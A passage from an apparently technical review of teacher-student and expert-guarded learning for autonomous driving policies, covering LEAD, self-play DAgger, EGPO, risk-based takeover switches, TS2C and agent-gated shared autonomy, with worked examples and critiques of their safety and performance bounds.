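In *LEAD*, published in December 2025, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a student learns more from an expert that has less of this information. They call the problem in the van example visibility asymmetry. They removed road users outside the student's camera view from PDM-Lite's inputs, taking account of the weather and time of day. The expert also stopped using traffic lights that the cameras could not capture. A student can learn from such an expert to brake when a child comes into view. To learn to slow down beforehand, the student needs an expert that also drives more cautiously when it can see less, and Nguyen and colleagues made theirs drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain.

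Nguyen and colleagues also describe an uncertainty asymmetry, meaning that the student can't measure what it sees as precisely as the expert can. Suppose an oncoming car is 30 metres away and moving at 10 metres per second, and the expert needs 2.5 seconds to turn across its path. The expert knows the exact speed, so it can turn with half a second to spare. If a student estimates 10 metres per second but the car is really doing 12, the same decision leaves no margin. They therefore enlarged the outlines of oncoming vehicles in the expert's collision checks, so that it waits for bigger gaps. The new expert also brakes for visible hazards nearby, even if it doesn't predict a collision.

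The remaining mismatch, intent asymmetry, concerns the route. The expert follows a detailed line along the road, while the student received only a single target point ahead. When that point lay in the next lane, the student steered aggressively towards it and ignored the traffic. Nguyen and colleagues gave the student the previous, current and next target points, and removed a small module near the network's output that had given the target too much influence. The new student, TransFuser v6, commits fewer infractions overall but strays from its route more often, because it no longer steers sharply back towards the target.

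The changes were introduced one at a time, so the expert's contribution can be separated from the student's. The scores are averages over three trained networks.

| Training set-up | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Old student, original PDM-Lite expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Old student, LEAD expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Module removed from the student | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
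| More varied data, wider camera view, radar | 62 | 95.2 |

The gain of 11.5 points in the second row came from demonstrations that the student could follow. The LEAD expert drives no better than PDM-Lite, as both score 73 on Longest6 v2. On Bench2Drive, the new expert added only 1.4 points. The largest gain on Longest6 v2, about 20 points, came with the final step, in which the training data also grew from 40 to 73 hours.

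The score of 95 on Bench2Drive is 8 points above the previous best, but it overstates the student's reliability. The benchmark consists of 220 routes of about 150 metres, and an infraction near the end of such a short route lowers the score only slightly. The student finished 87% of the routes without any infraction, compared with 97% for the LEAD expert.

Town13 is a much harder test, because Nguyen and colleagues kept all data from that town out of training. Their student's driving score rose from 1.1 to 3.5, but PDM-Lite scores 36 on the same routes. The student's distance-adjusted score rose from 2.1 to 4.0, and reached 14.7 when the training data included Town13. Removing the asymmetries helped a good deal in familiar towns, but the student still drove poorly on long routes in an unfamiliar one.

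### From simulated images to real ones

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether LEAD's data would help with real camera images. Adding the data raised the score from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM v1, from 28.3 to 31.4 on NAVSIM v2, and from 7.51 to 7.76 on a Waymo benchmark of rare events, where the human reference scores 8.10. These benchmarks rate short planned paths, and the policy never drives a car on a road. Nguyen and colleagues used only the simulator's perception labels, such as where objects are, and left out the expert's paths because the expert drives differently from the people in the real recordings. The gains are therefore not evidence that the expert's driving style transfers.

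They attribute much of the remaining gap between student and expert to behaviour cloning, whose errors compound, and suggest DAgger as a remedy. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, combined DAgger with self-play. They trained their own teacher, a smaller version of the Gigaflow policy, on the true scene. The student works from simple drawings in which vehicles are boxes and lanes are strips, and it controls every car in the scene. For each situation the students get into, the simulator branches off a copy in which the teachers take over for a short stretch. The path a teacher drives becomes the student's target.

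A student learns far more efficiently by asking a teacher for the right path than by trial and error. In a trial with a small network, reinforcement learning needed about 3,000 times as many steps as DAgger to reach a driving score of 60 from the same images. Rowe and colleagues then retrained the part of the student that interprets images, using real photographs paired with matching drawings, and left the planning part unchanged.

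They tested the result in HUGSIM, a simulator with photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. Their best self-play student scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. With a simpler network, the self-play student scored 33.2 and the imitator 20.7. On the most difficult scenes the imitator did better, scoring 32.5 against the best self-play student's 21.6. The student tended to give way to aggressive vehicles and get stuck, whereas the imitator drove fast enough to get away from them. In collisions, the imitator was moving at 5.3 metres per second on average, and the self-play student at 2.0.

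The student never copied a human's path, but its training still relied on human driving. The scenes and the movements of pedestrians and cyclists came from nuPlan's recordings, and the photographs came from cars that people drove. The hidden child also remains a problem because, even with DAgger, the teacher bases its answers on the true scene. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that a student may be unable to work out the teacher's action when something blocks its view.

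### What a good teacher costs now

Xue and colleagues' 2023 claim that a good teacher is often expensive or impossible to obtain no longer holds for policies that train in a simulator on the true scene. A Gigaflow run costs less than $8,000 in computing and CaRL needs eight GPUs for a week, while Waymo's demonstrations took more than 220 working years. PDM-Lite is also open-source, and Nguyen and colleagues have published the code, data and models for *LEAD*. The price of a run doesn't include the work of getting the simulator and the reward right, so Gigaflow's low computing cost is harder for others to match, as the Tartu results show.

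These experts are good at negotiating with other vehicles and at recovering from awkward positions, which human logs seldom show. They are less reliable on anything the reward leaves out, such as who has priority at a stop line. They have also driven only in simulators. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world must wait until someone transfers such a policy to a real car, and Jaeger and colleagues leave that step to future work. Sisask and colleagues consider the collision rates too high for the streets of Tartu.

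The 2023 claim is stronger for a teacher for a real car, because such a teacher has to work from the car's sensor data. Gigaflow's results on nuPlan and Waymax weaken the claim somewhat. The scenes in these benchmarks come from real perception data, in which traffic lights are missing and objects appear at the last moment, and the policy coped with these flaws without extra training. But software had already turned the sensor data into a map and a list of objects, and each scene lasted at most 14 seconds.

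Driverless robotaxis are better evidence that a strong policy can exist on real roads, since nobody in the car can correct it. But a low crash rate would reflect the whole service, including its sensors, maps and any remote help, so it would not show how well the same policy would drive another car. A fleet operator can also train a model that is too large for the car's computer and distil it into a smaller one. If both models receive the same sensor data, the teacher never acts on information the student lacks, so the problem of the hidden child does not arise. Outside researchers can use such a teacher only if the operator shares it. Otherwise, they can use a simulated expert, with the limits described above, or a teacher that drives imperfectly.

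## How a teacher policy guards a learning driver

A developer can use an expert policy to supervise a student policy as well as to provide demonstrations. The student drives, and the expert takes over when the student is about to do something the expert would be unlikely to do. The standard example is Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO; Peng et al., 2021). Its safety guarantee and its results both depend on an expert that drives well.

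### One step under guard

At each step, the student proposes an action a, which combines steering with acceleration or braking. The switch looks up E(a|s), the probability that the expert would take a in situation s. If E(a|s) is at least a threshold η, the car carries out a. Otherwise it carries out an action drawn from the expert's policy, and the algorithm records an intervention.

Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead, and the expert has a 70% chance of steering left, a 28% chance of braking and a 2% chance of carrying straight on. With η = 0.1, a student that proposes braking keeps control, even though the expert would steer left more often. A student that proposes carrying straight on is overridden for that step, and the car steers left or brakes instead.

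The student learns from its own steps and from the expert's, which the algorithm stores separately as demonstrations. EGPO uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method that trains one network to estimate the action value Q and another to choose actions with a high Q. When the expert intervenes, the car doesn't carry out the student's action, so there is no record of what would have followed, and the first network may overestimate that action's Q. EGPO therefore lowers the estimated Q of the student's actions and raises that of the expert's in situations where the expert took over. This technique comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed recordings.

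The switch measures only disagreement with the expert and contains no rule about distances or speeds. Peng and colleagues also tried a hand-written switch, which intervened when the car came too close to another vehicle or to the edge of the road. The student trained with that switch completed 57% of its test drives, compared with 85% for EGPO. They attribute this to the difficulty of writing rules that cover every dangerous situation.

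### What the safety bound promises

Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how often the car gets into an unsafe state during training. They assume that in every situation, the chance that the expert's next action leads to an unsafe state is at most ε. Let V be the expected number of unsafe steps while the guard is on, with later steps counting for less according to the discount factor γ. Then

V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × [1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)]

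Here K is the size of the largest set of actions that the switch would accept in any one situation. If steering and acceleration each range from −1 to 1, all possible actions cover an area of 4, so K = 0.5 means the switch never accepts more than an eighth of them.

With ε = 0.0001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.1 and K = 0.5, the expert driving alone would have a V of at most ε/(1 − γ) = 0.01. The term 1/η adds 10 to the bracket to account for unsafe actions that the switch wrongly accepts. These must be rare, because the expert seldom takes an unsafe action and the switch accepts only actions that the expert might well take. The last term adds 99 × 0.5 = 49.5 to account for acceptable actions that lead to situations where even the expert may later fail. The whole bound is 0.01 × 60.5, or about 0.6.

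If every step were unsafe, V would be 100, so a value of 0.6 corresponds to roughly one unsafe step in 165. The cars in these experiments made about five decisions per second, so that is one unsafe step every 33 seconds. The guarantee is therefore weak, even with an expert that fails only once in 10,000 steps. It is weaker still when the calculation gives more weight to later steps. With γ = 0.999 and the other values unchanged, the bound allows about 5% of steps to be unsafe. A higher η tightens the bound because the switch then accepts fewer actions.

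The bound applies to the average over many drives with the expert on guard, not to any single drive or to the student driving alone. The assumption about ε is also strong, since it must hold in every situation, even an icy bend that the student has entered too fast. Even in ordinary test drives, the expert that Peng and colleagues used had 1.26 safety violations per drive. Drives lasted at most 1,500 steps, so its failure rate was at least 0.0008 per step. With that ε, the bound in the example rises from 0.6 to about 5.

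The proof also has a gap when actions are continuous. One step assumes that the student's probability for an action never exceeds 1, but steering angles have a probability density, which can be much higher than 1 over a narrow range. With the numbers above, the expert could have a density of 0.1 over an unsafe band of steering 0.001 wide and still fail only once in 10,000 steps. A student that always steered within that band would pass the switch and fail every time. The bound holds for a student that chooses from separate actions, such as "brake" or "steer left".

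### When bad driving earns a good reward

The reward at each step depends on what the car does, no matter which policy is driving. Suppose the student would earn 3 points on a stretch of road by driving alone, and the expert would earn 10. The student then gets more reward by proposing an action bad enough to make the expert take over than by driving as well as it can. It can therefore learn to propose dangerous actions all the time and never learn to drive.

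Peng and colleagues foresaw this and set a limit C of 20 interventions per drive. To enforce it, they use a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works like a price on interventions. Training maximises

expected return − λ × (expected interventions − C)

Another network estimates how many interventions each action will lead to, so the student can learn to avoid actions that make the expert intervene several seconds later.

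The difficulty is in setting the price. The usual method raises λ a little after every round of training in which interventions exceed the limit. The price therefore keeps rising until the student is back within the limit, by which time it may be far too high, and training swings from one extreme to the other. EGPO instead uses a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that also keeps ovens at a steady temperature. If δ is the number of interventions above the limit, the controller sets

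λ = 5δ + 0.01 × (sum of δ over all rounds) + 0.1 × (change in δ since the last round)

If the student needs 60 interventions per drive in the first round and 30 in the next, δ falls from 40 to 10. The penalty on interventions falls from about 200 to 50 + 0.5 − 3 = 47.5, whereas the usual method would have raised it again.

When Peng and colleagues removed the limit, the student learned to head straight for the edge of the road. When they tested it without the expert, it completed none of its drives, and its return was 38 instead of 388. When they kept the limit but removed the PID controller, the student completed 67% of its drives.

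The student receives the same penalty for an intervention whether it got into trouble through lack of skill or provoked the intervention because it has learned to rely on the expert. This seems to do little harm, because the student also learns from interventions. When Peng and colleagues set the driving reward to zero, so that the student learned only from the expert's interventions, it still completed 79% of its test drives.

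### How well the guarded student drove

Peng and colleagues ran the experiments in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new road layouts. They used 100 scenes for training and another 50 for testing, with dense traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. The car received its own speed and position, directions to its destination, and 240 lidar-like distance readings. It earned reward for moving along the route and 20 points for arriving, and each collision added 1 to a separate safety cost.

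The student trained for about 200,000 steps, equivalent to 11 hours of driving. The table compares it with students trained in other ways, all driving without an expert.

| Training method | Return | Safety cost per drive | Drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 392 | 1.26 | 86% |
| EGPO | 388 | 0.56 | 85% |
| Conservative Q-learning from the expert's recordings | 374 | 0.24 | 72% |
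| SAC with a penalty for collisions | 346 | 8.68 | 68% |
| DAgger | 346 | 0.67 | 66% |
| SAC with a limit on safety cost | 334 | 2.21 | 65% |
| Behaviour cloning | 362 | 0.13 | 57% |

EGPO's student completed almost as many drives as the expert and had fewer collisions. The behaviour clone had the lowest safety cost, but it averaged only 15 kilometres per hour, against 27.5 for EGPO, and left many drives unfinished. The guard kept the safety cost during training close to zero, far below what the bound allows.

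The 200,000 steps do not include the expert's own training. Peng and colleagues trained the expert by reinforcement learning for a long time, in batches of 160,000 steps, each nearly as long as the student's entire training. They also doubled the penalty for collisions and added penalties for dangerous actions. EGPO therefore saves experience only if the expert already exists or can teach many students. A developer who has to train an expert for the purpose, in the same simulator and with the same inputs, could use that expert to drive instead.

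At η = 0, the expert never intervenes and the method becomes ordinary SAC. Above 0.05, performance falls as η rises because the student has less freedom to explore.

### Disagreement as a measure of danger

There is a mathematical reason to expect that disagreement will work as a warning sign. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How To Guide Your Learner*, relate it to the return that the car loses if the student acts for one step and the expert drives from then on. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, then

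return lost ≤ D × number of steps left

where D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. D is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the policies never choose the same action. With D = 0.02 and 100 steps left, the student can lose at most 2 points. A student that closely matches a good expert is therefore safe to leave in control.

A large disagreement, however, may cause no loss. If the expert always passes the stopped lorry on the left and the student always passes it on the right, D is 1 and the bound is 100 points. A switch based on disagreement would intervene here, even though the actual loss may be zero.

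*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) points out that any fixed limit on how far the student's action may differ from the expert's is too strict in some places and too lax in others. On a wide, empty road, the student can safely steer quite differently from the expert, but beside a wall a small difference may cause a crash. A measure of danger should therefore account for the situation as well as the difference between the two actions.

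Menda and colleagues use the student's uncertainty to decide who drives. They train several networks on the same demonstrations and measure how much the networks' actions vary. The student drives only if its average action is close to the expert's and the variance is low. If the networks output steering values of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.09, the demonstrations probably included similar situations. If they output −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the demonstrations probably did not, and the expert drives. The method assumes that unfamiliar situations tend to be dangerous, because experts avoid danger and their demonstrations therefore contain few dangerous situations.

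Menda and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot, where it improved both safety and learning. It did less well when Liu and colleagues tried it in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The expert rarely intervened, and the student drove much worse than one trained by plain behaviour cloning. Liu and colleagues also object that earlier switching rules are based on intuition and have settings that are hard to tune. Their method automatically adjusts its threshold based on the student's recent error rate and the frequency of interventions.

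### Predicting trouble without asking the expert

EGPO consults the expert at every step. When the expert is a person or a slow program, the switch needs a way to determine when to consult it. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a small additional network, the safety policy, to predict from the camera image whether the student's steering would differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. They counted such situations as unsafe and ignored braking.

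Zhang and Cho tested this method, SafeDAgger, in a car-racing simulator. A student that had only learned by imitation could not drive reliably alone. Once the safety policy could hand control to the expert, the car completed all its test laps, with the expert driving 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. They then trained the student further on the situations the safety policy had flagged. After three rounds, the student completed the laps by itself. A version that predicted disagreement one second ahead, which would give the expert some warning, showed a similar trend.

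Predicted disagreement has the same weakness as actual disagreement, and uncertainty alone can miss dangers in familiar places. A student may have driven through a narrow gap between parked cars a hundred times and still scrape one of them on every tenth attempt. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combine novelty with risk, which they define as

risk = 1 − estimated probability that the student will complete the task

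A second network learns this probability from past attempts, counting success for less the later it comes. The supervisor chooses how often to be called in, such as in 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold at the level that novelty or risk exceeded in that share of past steps. Control returns to the student only when its risk falls below the median and its proposed action is close to the supervisor's. This test is stricter than the one for calling in the supervisor, which prevents control from switching back and forth.

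Hoque and colleagues had a person supervise a simulated robot arm that threaded a ring over a peg. After training, the arm succeeded on its own in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 24 for SafeDAgger. When they removed either novelty or risk from the switch, the arm succeeded in 49. The better result required about 44 supervisor actions per attempt instead of 20, though in fewer and longer interventions. A robot arm can stop and wait for help, which a car on a motorway cannot do, so these numbers may not carry over to driving.

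### Risk scores for cars

More recent work calculates risk from signals specific to driving. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, present a system called RAIL that combines three warning signs, each scaled from 0 to 1. One, c, is the mismatch between the planned and actual curvature of the car's path. Another, t, rises as the time to a collision shrinks, and l measures how unusual the lidar readings are. The risk score is

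risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3c)(1 − 0.4t)(1 − 0.3l)

If a collision is close (t = 0.9) and the other two signs are at 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.97 × 0.64 × 0.97, or about 0.40. That is above RAIL's threshold of 0.3, so the system responds. With these weights, only the collision sign can push the score above the threshold by itself, although Wasif and colleagues say that one strong warning sign is enough to raise the score. A steering fault or a false lidar reading at its maximum value of 1 gives a score of exactly 0.3 if the other signs are at zero.

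When the score is too high, RAIL blends the student's action with that of a simple safety rule, such as a speed cap or extra braking, instead of handing the car to an expert policy. A learned selector chooses which rule to apply, and a person can override both the student and the rule at any time. EGPO's safety bound does not apply to RAIL because control is blended.

In MetaDrive, RAIL's student completed 85% of its test drives after 30,000 training steps, and it committed 29 safety violations during training. An earlier method in which a person mentors the student did equally well, so the risk score added little in ordinary driving. SAC with a collision penalty but no guard completed 83% after a million steps and committed about 2,800 violations during training. The guard therefore reduced violations and training time much more than it improved the final driving.

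RAIL's advantage was clearer when Wasif and colleagues simulated attacks on the car. In one test, they added false steering or pedal commands for five of every 30 seconds. RAIL crashed or left the road in 34% of these drives, compared with 65% for the mentor method. A person had to take over in 37% of drives with RAIL and 74% with the mentor method. When they removed the collision sign from the score, RAIL completed only 67% of ordinary drives, but removing the lidar sign made little difference. In CARLA, RAIL completed 41% of drives and the mentor method 38%, but RAIL had slightly more safety violations.

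*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system whose takeover threshold varies with the situation. SAGE predicts the next few steps and calculates risk by combining the predicted chance of a safety violation with the uncertainty of the prediction. An expert takes over if this risk exceeds the threshold, which falls when recent predictions have been inaccurate. Suppose the threshold can vary between 0.2 and 0.6. On a familiar road it might be 0.56, so a risk of 0.4 would leave the student in control. On an unfamiliar road it might fall to 0.24, and the expert would take over at the same risk.

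Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulated driving and with a small ground robot, and the vehicles did their tasks no worse. One possible weakness is the uncertainty measure, which averages several networks' uncertainty about their own predictions. If the networks are all confident but contradict one another, this average stays low until the predictions turn out to be wrong. The variance that Menda and colleagues use would show the disagreement immediately.

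A better switch can improve the timing of takeovers, but not the expert's driving. Peng and colleagues also trained EGPO students with experts that completed only 60% and 30% of drives. With weaker experts, there were more safety violations during training, and the student's return was lower afterwards. They suspect that a poor expert makes the switch intervene erratically. Such a switch also rejects good actions that the expert would not have chosen, which is a bigger problem when the student is the better driver. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex* that the teacher's ability also limits the student's. They train a teacher that is easier to obtain, using a simple simulator, and let it intervene based on the estimated value of the student's action instead.

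## Learning from a teacher that drives imperfectly

In 2023, Xue and colleagues used an overtaking example to explain why a switch like EGPO's needs a good expert. Suppose a car comes up behind a slow vehicle, and the student would overtake but the teacher would stay behind. If the switch intervenes whenever the two disagree, the teacher takes over each time the student begins to pull out. The student then gets no experience of overtaking, even though it might have learned to do it well. Xue and colleagues designed Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C) for teachers that may drive worse than the student eventually will.

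### Intervening only when an action costs too much

TS2C compares expected returns instead of actions. The teacher takes over if

V_t(s) − average of Q_t(s, a) > ε

V_t and Q_t are the value and action-value functions of the teacher's policy, so Q_t(s, a) is the value of taking the student's action a for one step and then letting the teacher drive. The average is over all the actions the student might choose in this situation, weighted by their probabilities. The left-hand side is therefore the expected loss in value from letting the student choose one action, and the student keeps control as long as this loss is at most ε.

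Behind the slow vehicle, V_t might be 50. If the student pulls out and the teacher then steers back into the lane, the car loses half a point, so Q_t is 49.5. That loss is below the threshold of 1.2 that Xue and colleagues used for driving, so the student keeps control. The switch repeats the comparison from the new position at the next step, so the student can complete the overtake in a series of steps that each lose little. If a lorry were coming the other way, Q_t for pulling out might be 20, and the teacher would take over.

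*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses a similar rule. The rule decides when a backup policy replaces the student based on an action's advantage, Q − V, which is the gain or loss from taking that action once. The student is penalized for the actions that led to the replacement. The backup policy has to be safe. TS2C doesn't require a safe teacher, but its guarantee is weaker when the teacher is worse.

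### Warm-up, doubt and the price of help

TS2C begins with a warm-up to estimate V_t and Q_t. For 50,000 steps, the teacher drives with random noise added to its actions, and ten neural networks learn Q_t from the results. The noise takes the car into situations the teacher would normally avoid but the networks will have to evaluate once the student is driving.

Xue and colleagues list a noise variance of 0.5 (a standard deviation of about 0.7) for controls that range from −1 to 1. At five decisions per second, the warm-up is nearly three hours of erratic driving before the guard is in place. This is harmless in a simulator, but a developer with a real car would need a safer way to collect the data. The training formula also adds noise to the teacher's later actions, so the networks estimate the value of a less steady driver than the one that will take over.

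The ten networks start from different random weights and learn from the same data. TS2C uses their average estimate in the rule above, and it also gives the teacher control when their estimates differ too much. Suppose V_t is 50, five networks put the value of the student's action at 47, and the other five put it at 51. The average is 49, so the expected loss of 1 point is below the threshold. But the variance is 4, above the limit of 2.5, so the teacher drives. Such disagreement suggests that the car is in a situation that seldom came up during the warm-up.

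The student learns with soft actor-critic from every step, whether it or the teacher was driving. Each time the teacher takes over, the student loses 1 point of reward for the previous step. TS2C keeps this penalty fixed, whereas EGPO adjusts its penalty for interventions during training. Xue and colleagues note that a task with larger or smaller rewards may need a different penalty. In their tests, the penalty and the ensemble of networks both affected the results, but the exact limit on the variance made little difference.

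The penalty also reduces the distribution shift that the student faces when it later drives alone. Using the measure of disagreement D from the previous section, which runs from 0 to 1, Xue and colleagues' bound on this mismatch is

difference in situations ≤ βγ/(1 − γ) × average D

The difference is 0 if the student alone meets the same mix of situations and 1 if it meets entirely different ones. β is the share of all disagreement that falls on steps where the teacher drives. With γ = 0.99 and an average D of 0.2, a β of 1 gives a limit of 19.8, which has no effect because the difference never exceeds 1. A β of 0.02 gives a limit of about 0.4.

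### How much return the car can lose

The guarantee for TS2C follows from a standard result called the performance difference lemma. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy over a whole drive. Then

J(π_b) − J(π_t) = expected sum of γⁿ × [Q_t(sₙ, aₙ) − V_t(sₙ)] over the steps n = 0, 1, 2, …

where the situations and actions are those of the behaviour policy π_b, the mixture that actually drives. In other words, the mixture's return differs from the teacher's by the sum of all the one-step gains and losses along the way.

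When the teacher drives, the average gain or loss is zero, because the average of Q_t over the teacher's own actions is V_t. When the student drives, the rule ensures that the average loss is at most ε. Let b be the share of steps in which the teacher drives, with later steps counting for less. The discounted weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the student drives a share 1 − b of them, so

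J(π_b) ≥ J(π_t) − (1 − b)ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100. If ε = 0.1 and b = 0.1, the car loses at most 0.9 × 0.1/0.01 = 9 points compared with the teacher driving alone. The second trigger does not weaken this result, since it only adds steps in which the teacher drives. The formula limits only the loss, so the mixture may do much better than the teacher.

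In the published theorem, however, b is the disagreement-weighted rate β from the bound on distribution shift. This is a mistake because the proof works only with the plain intervention rate. Suppose that 90% of steps are on open road and 10% at junctions, whatever the car does, and that the teacher scores 1 point at every step. On open road, the student copies the teacher nine times in ten and otherwise does something that scores nothing. On average it scores 0.1 points less per step than the teacher, so it keeps control. At junctions, everything the student does scores nothing, so the teacher drives. The teacher alone would have a return of 100, and the mixture has 91.

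With the plain rate b = 0.1, the formula gives 91. But the policies disagree completely at junctions and 10% of the time on open road, so junctions account for 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 53%, of the disagreement. If b is this share, 0.53, the formula gives a minimum return of 95.3, which the car does not reach. The appendix restates the theorem without the factor 1 − b. That version is correct under either definition of b, but it allows a loss of 10 points instead of 9.

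The guarantee is much weaker with the settings from the driving experiments. Xue and colleagues chose thresholds so that the teacher drove less than 5% of the time. With ε = 1.2, the permitted loss is then at least 0.95 × 1.2/0.01 = 114 points, which is more than the total return of a car that earns 1 point per step. The guarantee also depends on the teacher's return, although the paper's abstract describes the safety guarantee as unaffected by how well the teacher performs. If the teacher's return is only 20 and the permitted loss is 9 points, the guaranteed minimum return is 11.

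A related bound covers safety. If the switch uses a combined reward, from which η points come off for each safety violation, then

C(π_b) ≤ C(π_t) + (1 − b)ε/[η(1 − γ)] + [J(π_b) − J(π_t)]/η

where C is the expected discounted number of violations. With η = 20 and the other values from the first example, the middle term is 9/20 = 0.45. If the mixture also earns 30 points more than the teacher by driving faster, the last term allows another 1.5 violations. A designer who wants a safer car therefore has to choose a large η, or the car may pay for extra speed with collisions.

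The rule is also dangerous because it averages over the student's possible actions. If the student has a 1% chance of choosing an action that loses 100 points, and its other actions lose nothing, the expected loss is 1 point. This is below the threshold of 1.2, so the teacher does not step in, even when the student chooses the bad action. EGPO avoids this by checking the specific action the student proposes.

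### Whether a weak teacher caps the student

Xue and colleagues also analysed a switch based on disagreement. In their version, the teacher takes over if the student gives too low a probability to the actions that the teacher would choose. They prove that the mixture's return then differs from the teacher's, in either direction, by at most

√2 × (1 − b) × R_max × √(H − ε)/(1 − γ)²

R_max is the highest reward per step, H is the entropy of the teacher's actions, or how varied they are, and ε is now a threshold on the logarithm of a probability. They conclude that the teacher's performance sets an upper limit on the mixture's. But with γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, b = 0.1 and a square-root term equal to 0.5, the formula gives about 6,364. No return can exceed 100 with these values, so the formula does not rule out a mixture that drives perfectly under a terrible teacher. It could restrict the mixture's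 return only if the square-root term were below about 0.008.

In the appendix, Xue and colleagues defend the squared factor 1/(1 − γ)² by citing similar bounds in earlier work, and say that further assumptions could tighten the other constants. They regard the single factor 1/(1 − γ) in their own guarantee as a theoretical advantage of the value-based rule. Some of that advantage comes from the units, because the value threshold is already in points, while the disagreement threshold has to be converted from probabilities into points, which introduces the second factor. A 10% chance of an action that ruins the drive can lower the expected score by 10 points out of 100, so a value threshold of 0.1 points already requires very careful driving.

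The term H also has the wrong sign in the derivation. If a teacher chooses evenly among four actions, even an exact copy of it gives those actions an average log probability of −1.39. With ε = −1, the switch would override that copy at every step but would never override a copy of a completely predictable teacher. More varied teachers therefore intervene more under this rule. The appendix's opposite claim makes more sense for EGPO's own switch, where a varied teacher accepts a wider range of student actions.

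The overtaking example supports a cap better than the formula does. If the switch is so strict that it lets through only the teacher's own actions, the mixture drives exactly like the teacher and can't do better. A looser switch leaves some room for improvement. EGPO's student, for instance, had fewer collisions than its expert. We need experiments to find out how much a weak teacher holds a student back in practice.

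### Manoeuvres that the teacher cannot finish

Q_t assumes that the teacher drives on after the student's action, so the rule can reject a good manoeuvre because the teacher would complete it badly. In the overtaking example, suppose the student could get past safely and earn a return of 80, but the teacher would struggle in the oncoming lane and have a 10% chance of a crash that costs 50 points. Q_t is then 45 for pulling out and 50 for staying behind. The loss of 5 points is well above the threshold, so the rule rejects the manoeuvre without taking the student's return of 80 into account.

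This assumption is reasonable for safety during training, because the teacher might have to take over halfway through a manoeuvre. But it means TS2C gives the student freedom mainly where the teacher can recover. Xue and colleagues show one scene in which their student overtakes a car that a disagreement-based switch would have kept it behind. They did not separately test how the method handles manoeuvres beyond the teacher's ability.

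However, if the teacher is so poor that it would crash within seconds whatever the student does now, V_t and Q_t are both low and nearly equal, so the switch seldom intervenes. The student can then learn almost as freely as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but with little protection. This may partly explain why a bad teacher does so little harm to the student's final performance under TS2C.

### Results with weak teachers

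Most of the experiments used MetaDrive, again with 100 scenes for training and 50 for testing. Xue and colleagues trained a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and saved it at three stages to get teachers of high, medium and low performance. They ran each method with four random seeds. TS2C's student settled at a similar return within 200,000 steps with every teacher, and outperformed the imperfect ones.

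Students trained with EGPO or Importance Advising did much worse with the medium and low teachers. In Importance Advising, a 2013 method, the teacher intervenes where the values of possible actions vary widely. Both methods also had more safety violations during training than TS2C. The teacher's share of the driving fell quickly under TS2C but stayed high under EGPO because the student kept choosing actions different from the teacher's.

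These methods differ in more than the switch, so the most useful comparison comes from Xue and colleagues, who put a disagreement-based switch into TS2C itself and got poor results. Their experiment gives better evidence than the theorem does that such a switch holds the student back.

It is unsurprising that a student can outperform a weak teacher, because the student also learns from the reward, and plain reinforcement learning can also surpass that teacher given enough time. The teacher makes learning faster and safer. With the medium teacher, TS2C's student had a higher return, and fewer violations during training, than students trained by soft actor-critic or PPO without a teacher.

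The method also worked with teachers that Xue and colleagues trained by soft actor-critic and by behaviour cloning. EGPO did very badly with the soft actor-critic teacher. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's predictability, since few of the student's actions were likely enough under its policy for EGPO to allow them.

Xue and colleagues tried three tasks without cars in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. TS2C beat soft actor-critic on all three, but EGPO was best at balancing a pendulum. That task has a single control, and they suggest that the student only had to adjust the teacher's actions slightly. EGPO struggled with the other two tasks, a walking robot and a hopping robot, where the best actions were further from the teacher's.

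The teachers were all neural networks, not people. They never tired and saw the same inputs as the student, and most had trained on the same kind of reward. TS2C also needs that reward at every step to estimate V_t and Q_t, and Xue and colleagues name this requirement as its main limitation. A human supervisor on a real road doesn't provide a reward or a value estimate.

### A learned switch for human teachers

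*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, 2025) addresses both problems. It assumes that people get tired, misjudge danger and suffer network delays when they control a vehicle remotely, but can still tell which of two attempts was better. In agent-gated shared autonomy (AGSA), a learned function called the gating agent decides when to call the person, who does not have to watch the rest of the time.

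When the call comes, the person judges whether it was justified and drives for a fixed number of steps, four in the main experiments. Afterwards, they compare this stretch of driving with their previous one. A network learns a reward from these comparisons, using a formula that also appears in the training of chatbots on human preferences:

probability that the new stretch is better = exp(new)/[exp(new) + exp(old)]

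Here "new" and "old" are the total learned rewards of the two stretches. If they are 3 and 2, the predicted probability that the person prefers the new stretch is 73%. If the person prefers the old stretch, training lowers the new total relative to the old one.

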